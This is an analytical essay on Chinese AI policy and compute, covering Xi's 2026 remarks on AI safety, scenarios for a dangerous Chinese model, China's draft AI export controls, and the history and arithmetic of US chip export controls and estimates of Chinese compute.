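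Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins, and Triolo, a consultant and former US government analyst, discussed which phrases officials would act on. They picked out "secure and orderly development" and the governance of AI agents, along with Xi's unusually long treatment of safety. They also discussed anquan, which means both "safety" and "security", so a promise of anquan can refer to runaway AI, hacking or political control. They could not yet tell which agency would be responsible for AI safety. ChinaTalk's team mostly asked what Xi believes, which is harder to check than whether particular phrases later appear in regulations.

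Schneider singled out a passage in which Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. Xi had used nearly the same three terms at the study session in April 2025, when ChinaTalk's contributor found them strikingly new. The repetition shows that the idea has lasted, which fits Zhang's view that Chinese statements on AI have been consistent for years, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built such a system.

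### Three scenarios for a dangerous model

ChinaTalk's staff had already described three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. Anthropic had first shared Mythos with selected companies through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software.

| Scenario | Writer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Let It Rip | Zakaria | The lab publishes the model as usual, and officials react only after any damage |
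| China's Glasswing | Ottinger | Officials and selected companies test the model and fix software before a wider release |
| Black Box | Zhang | The state takes the model for its own use, partly nationalises the lab and allows only a weakened public version |

Schneider, Zakaria and Ottinger each gave the Black Box a 15% chance. Zhang defended it, arguing that China has many labs, so the state could take one lab's best model and leave the others to compete abroad. Schneider also put the question to several AI models, getting answers including 30% from DeepSeek and 45% from Kimi, but these aren't evidence of what Beijing plans. The team's 15% forecast is hard to score because they set no date for it in the discussion.

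They disagreed mainly about what the government would know. Zakaria argued that it can't seize a dangerous model until somebody recognises the danger, and he didn't think regulators tested for hacking or biological capabilities. Zhang replied that the Cyberspace Administration probably keeps in close contact with the labs, whatever the written rules require. Ottinger thought a Chinese Glasswing was fairly likely but expected bitter infighting, because the companies that would have to share the model are building rivals to it. She also warned that labs would do only as much on safety as the law demands.

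### The draft export controls

Three months after Xi's speech, on 16 October 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. Rong (荣), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, set out the thresholds for AI models. The core technology of a model would fall under the restrictions if any one of these applied:

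- training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Rong therefore expected little effect on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, even though they exceed the size limit, but Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would get no exemption. The ministries planned simplified licensing for open-source exports that need permission, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

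Xi's line on open source gave no hint of these rules. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that closed-door talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models began in June, the month before the speech. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part, and one option was to keep the most capable future models inside China. The press reported the talks, and Trivium China was discussing those reports on its podcast in July, while Xi was praising openness in public. Schneider's comparison with Davos holds up well here, although the draft is much milder than a reversal. As Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, but it isn't doing so.

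The draft is weak evidence of a race to AGI. Its thresholds do single out the most powerful models, which the earlier documents didn't. But the same list has 12 solar technologies and five from biomedicine, which is about what one would expect from officials who see AI as another valuable industry. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country. Rong offered a more specific motive, which is that the new list would give officials a clearer legal basis for stopping sales like that of Manus. Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, but Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026.

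The rules also weaken Zakaria's argument that Beijing has no way to catch a dangerous model in time. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register in advance to export the listed technologies, which include AI methods for finding software vulnerabilities. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Officials now have a chance to examine a model before it leaves the country, but it is still unknown whether they test its capabilities.

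## Chip figures and the case for export controls

The United States had been restricting chip sales to China for four years when Beijing drafted its own controls on AI exports. Washington has changed its rules repeatedly in that time, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips for China that stayed just within the limits.

### How the rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls. Aqib Zakaria traced their early stages in ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

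- October 2022: BIS barred sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and similar chips. The limits covered both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the A800 and H800.
- October 2023: BIS barred those two as well. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but enough fast memory to run finished models well.
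- April to August 2025: The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April, allowed them again in July, and then claimed 15% of the revenue.
- December 2025: Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 itself. A BIS rule of 15 January 2026 set the conditions.
- November 2026: BIS restricted remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

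In between, BIS closed a gap it had opened by accident. The Biden administration had deleted an explicit ban on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries because a new worldwide licence requirement covered them. The Trump administration then declined to enforce that requirement, and some companies concluded that the subsidiaries could buy Nvidia's best chips. On Sunday, 31 May 2026, BIS clarified that they could not. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, called the gap "just a bureaucratic screwup".

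### Schneider's position

In 2022 Schneider was mainly trying to predict how Beijing would respond to the export controls. Three years later, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he recalled writing article after article about the retaliation he expected, which didn't come. He concluded that China's leaders hadn't understood how much the controls mattered.

Schneider discussed the H20 with Lennart Heim and the historian Chris Miller in August 2025, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the reversal. He set out the arguments on both sides and made his own view conditional. Anyone certain that AI isn't a strategic technology should sell freely, he said, but the administration was promising AI dominance and calling China a major threat. He also thought it had got too little in return for the sales. He said it could have asked Beijing to stop harassing the Philippines, or spent the 15% on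 drones for Taiwan or on catching smugglers. These suggestions imply that he would have accepted some H20 sales on better terms.

Schneider was firmer about the H200. The subtitle of ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on that decision, "it's a disaster", quotes his guest Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank. Schneider himself called it ludicrous for Nvidia to promise that its chips would transform every field except the military. He said that if America withheld both chips and advanced chipmaking equipment, it could "confidently expect a continued U.S. advantage". If the sales went ahead, he thought it unclear who would lead in computing power over the next 5 to 15 years.

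In July 2026 Schneider appeared on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, hosted by Sebastian Mallaby. He said that AI's Western creators had long expected it to be deeply strange and disruptive, but that the Trump administration hadn't believed this before Anthropic's Mythos model. He thought the Chinese "still don't really believe it". He had already supported chip controls for years, so he evidently doesn't think the case for them depends on the Chinese government being determined to build AGI.

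ChinaTalk's guests have sometimes gone further. In *Ban the H20*, Somala called for an end to H20 sales while they were still legal, because newer reasoning models use much more compute when they answer questions. Somala's call for a ban shouldn't be taken as Schneider's position.

### Why controls act slowly

Heim and Huang argued in their January 2025 post that it was too early to call the controls a failure, as many people had after DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023, and chips keep working long after a ban. Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building them with hundreds of thousands. In their view, the controls would start to constrain Chinese companies when those companies needed to replace or expand their data centres.

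They also argued that controls constrain an industry more than any single training run. DeepSeek's own figures show why. It reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3's training run, on about 2,000 H800s:

2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,000 chips = 1,394 hours, or about 58 days

An embargo with even small leaks is unlikely to keep 2,000 chips from a determined company. Serving millions of users takes far more chips, and Heim and Huang estimate that this uses 60 to 80% of an AI company's compute. Companies also use these chips to generate synthetic training data and run experiments, so a shortage eventually slows research too.

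There is now plenty of evidence that Chinese AI companies are short of compute. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, Asia bureau chief of The Information, discussed why DeepSeek and Moonshot are shorter of compute than of money. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports the same impression from a tour of Chinese AI companies. But Moonshot still released a model close to the American frontier in July 2026. This is consistent with Heim and Huang's account, since they never claimed that controls would prevent one good model. But their argument is then hard to refute, because a weak Chinese model counts in its favour while a strong one doesn't count against it. A better test would be whether Chinese companies ration access, charge more or run fewer experiments than they would with more chips.

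### Huawei against Nvidia

How long a shortage lasts depends on how many chips China can make. For ChinaTalk in autumn 2025, Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology at the State Department and on Biden's National Security Council, compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans by multiplying the number of chips by their quality.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, was slightly worse on paper than Nvidia's H100, which was already three years old. Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as the 910C. Huawei planned nothing better until the end of 2027, by which time Nvidia's newest chip would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's.

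On quantity, the Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and press reports implied about 300,000. Nvidia was making around 5 million. McGuire expected Nvidia to make 7 to 8 million in 2027, so to match it Huawei would need:

7.5 million × 26 = 195 million chips

He rounded this to 200 million. Even if 30% of the chips worked and 75% of those survived packaging, Huawei would need about 11 million silicon wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produces about 17 million a year for all its customers.

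SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is much more optimistic about Huawei. It forecasts that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, will be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, and adds that Huawei is building its own factories. But that is 960,000 wafers a year, less than a tenth of what McGuire's calculation requires, so his conclusion would hold even if his numbers were far off. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, is another obstacle. China makes little of it, and the United States has banned its export there since December 2024.

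The figure of 26 is less secure because it relies on two companies' promises about future products and on McGuire's simplifying assumption that each would make only its best chip. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checked Liang's estimate that four of Huawei's newer Ascend 950s equal one Nvidia chip, and found that the number was between three and five for inference. So the gap in 2026 was still about fourfold, at least for inference, and most of the widening McGuire projected had yet to happen.

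Schneider called the analysis "very compelling", but asked whether Nvidia's total output was the right comparison, since Nvidia sells worldwide. McGuire answered that the United States has well over half of global compute. Chinese labs don't depend on Huawei alone.

### Compute from abroad

Zakaria tried to count everything that Chinese companies can use. He converted each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak arithmetic speed by the H100's. His middle estimates were:

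| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | |

The largest number is the least certain. Zakaria listed known and reported projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and gave each a range of possible sizes. He added a multiplier for undiscovered projects. A computer drew values from these ranges many times, which gave a plausible spread of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The calculation is transparent, but if the guess about undiscovered projects is wrong, drawing more values won't correct it.

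His share for rented compute is less sensitive to the smuggling figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher middle estimate, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025. Using that number would lower the rented share only to about 34%.

ChinaTalk found a second estimate reassuring. In the demand-side companion to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino started from what Chinese users and labs need and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He estimated that 237,000 were answering requests at any moment, raised this to 431,000 to allow for idle time, and added 128,000 for training. He then divided the total by 20%, his guess at the share of China's chips in use at any moment.

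This seems to count idle time twice. If 20% of all chips are working, he should divide only the working chips by 20%. Averaging his training hours over the year gives about 34,000 busy training chips:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 = about 1.4 million

That is half his published figure, so the match with Zakaria's count looks like a coincidence. Corvino had warned that both could be wrong in ways that cancelled out.

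The estimate also complicates Schneider's account of the American lead in compute. During the H200 episode, he cited a chart showing that the United States and its allies had about 13 times China's compute. Zakaria compared his figure of 2.8 million with a world total of 20 million, which leaves everyone else with about six times as much as China. Without the rented chips, the ratio is 10 to 1. Much of the American advantage over China therefore depends on who is allowed to rent chips in places like Johor.

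Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use this compute for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that the delay is not a major barrier and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data probably matter more. In the H200 episode, Schneider cited a Financial Times report that Chinese companies were already training models in Malaysia or Singapore, which fits better with the reader's view.

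### The 50,000 chips

ChinaTalk's introduction to the Waves interview repeated the "best guess" of SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had some 50,000 Hopper chips. It carelessly described this as orders of magnitude more than the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek acknowledged, when by count it is five times as many.

Performance is a fairer measure, but "Hopper" is the name of a whole generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, the H800 and the much slower H20. By Zakaria's conversions, an A100 is worth about 0.32 of an H100, an H800 is worth one, and an H20 about 0.15. The 10,000 A100s therefore equal about 3,150 H100s, and the comparison depends on the mix:

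| If the 50,000 chips were | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| All H100s or H800s | 50,000 | 16 |
| 20,000 H100s or H800s and 30,000 H20s | 24,500 | 8 |
| All H20s | 7,500 | 2.4 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "orders" would mean at least a hundredfold, and even the most generous mix is far below that.

Heim and Huang then wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly maintains a 50,000 H800 cluster". They presented a guess as a report, treated a mix of chips from one generation as all H800s, a strong model, and placed them all in one cluster. By Zakaria's count, China bought about 116,000 H800s in total, so DeepSeek would have had 43% of them.

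Liang's figure in the leaked minutes, the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, is close to the table's figure for the mixed fleet. But he had reason to understate it, and nobody has published an inventory. Heim and Huang used the 50,000 figure to argue that DeepSeek needed a lot of compute to discover its efficient methods. Their argument still holds with 20,000 chips, though the head start was smaller than they suggested.

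### Objections and replies

Many critics of the controls say that scarcity made Chinese labs better. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites a Brookings commentary that credits export restrictions and tighter financing with pushing Chinese developers towards efficient computation. Heim and Huang reply that a method that lets a poor lab match last year's model also lets a rich lab build a better one, especially when the poor lab publishes the method, as DeepSeek does. Somala worried that a country with a fifteenth of the hardware and 30 times the efficiency could run twice as much inference. His efficiency figure came from one comparison between a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model, and such a lead would last only until the Americans copied the methods behind it.

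Another objection to export controls is that every Nvidia chip sold in China takes a sale from Huawei and keeps Chinese programmers dependent on CUDA, Nvidia's software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting China addicted. Heim agreed that Huawei's software would improve more slowly with fewer users, but he thought Beijing would build up its chip industry whatever America sold. McGuire added that Chinese officials can reserve a market for every chip Huawei makes and let Nvidia meet the remaining demand. Schneider doubted that Alibaba or Tencent would stake their future on a supply that Trump could cut off with one social media post.

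These replies are a better argument against lifting the controls now than for having imposed them. Huawei was designing competitive AI chips in 2019, had them made at TSMC, and turned to Chinese factories only after it lost access to TSMC. The restrictions gave China's chip industry a customer it might otherwise have waited years for. Selling H200s won't reverse that, because Chinese buyers have learned that American supply is unreliable.

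Heim suggested renting chips to Chinese companies instead, because the owner can cut off a customer that misuses them. The November 2026 rule takes the opposite approach. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for blocking Chinese companies from using chips in data centres both abroad and in the United States, because they would otherwise move from one to the other. Heim's plan depends on knowing who the customers are, but Zakaria found that almost nobody knows this.

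The hardest objection for a publication like ChinaTalk, based on Chinese official statements, is that a ban achieves little if Beijing doesn't want the chips. After the H20 reversal, the Ministry of State Security warned of spying through foreign chips, the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over a supposed kill switch, and state television raised similar concerns. Miller offered three explanations: real fear among the security services, protection for Huawei, and pressure on Nvidia to lobby Washington. Schneider thought different ministries were probably pursuing different aims, much as American agencies do. He also warned that saying "we don't even want these chips" makes it easier for Washington to sell them.

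That is a sensible way to read official warnings, but it carries a risk that Schneider identified in 2021. If analysts treat a request for chips as a sign that China needs them and a refusal as a ploy, no Chinese statement can count against the controls. Purchases are a better guide than statements. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 ban, even though official guidance discouraged inefficient chips. When Zakaria wrote in 2026, however, H200 orders were still unconfirmed and "in regulatory limbo". If Beijing keeps turning away H200s that Washington has approved, it will become harder to argue that Beijing is bluffing.

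### Why restrict chips if Beijing isn't racing?

ChinaTalk's debate on AGI concluded that the Chinese government wasn't racing to build it. Schneider largely agrees, and he also supports export controls. Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 78* (2025) summarises him as saying that private capital drives Chinese AI and that compute is its critical bottleneck.

The two claims are compatible because they rest on different evidence. Party documents and ministry budgets are evidence of what the government wants, while founders' remarks and chip counts are evidence of what the labs lack. The case for keeping the labs short of chips also requires a judgement about American interests, and ChinaTalk's guests offer several. Miller argues that whoever leads in AI will gain political influence, as leaders in earlier technologies did. Alperovitch fears that chips inside China will go to the military and intelligence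 services, which can't put classified data on rented machines in Malaysia. McGuire argues that a long lead gives Washington time to write careful safety rules at home. None of these arguments depends on Beijing believing in AGI, and McGuire's would apply even if China's only plans for AI were commercial.

The strength of the case for export controls should depend partly on how China's leaders see AI. If they see it as an ordinary industry, there is less danger of a sudden state programme and more room to trade chips for concessions, as Schneider suggested over the H20. Restrictions might also persuade them that AI matters more than they had thought. By Schneider's account, Beijing didn't see how much the 2022 controls mattered, which implies that later rounds could make it realise this. ChinaTalk's guests spend much more time on whether controls work than on the risk that they make Beijing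 take AI more seriously.

The AGI debate treated belief in AGI as the real bottleneck for China, which seems to conflict with the chip figures and with Liang's complaint to Waves about the embargo on advanced chips. But the debate was about the government, while Liang was talking about his own company. He already believes in AGI and can't buy enough hardware, and the government could direct more to him if it believed too. Miller pointed out that SMIC still uses its best production lines to make large numbers of smartphone chips, which he took as a sign that Xi isn't convinced about AI.

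McGuire's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much a change of mind in China could add to its AI chip output. He supposed that 25 to 50% of SMIC's advanced production goes to AI chips, so devoting all of it to them would raise output two to four times, if China could also get enough memory. Huawei reportedly planned 600,000 Ascends for 2026, which would become 2.4 million at most. McGuire thought Huawei would need 200 million to match Nvidia in 2027. A change of mind alone therefore couldn't close the gap between the two countries' industries, but it could help one favoured lab a great deal. McGuire wondered whether China might keep DeepSeek competitive for a year or two by giving it everything.
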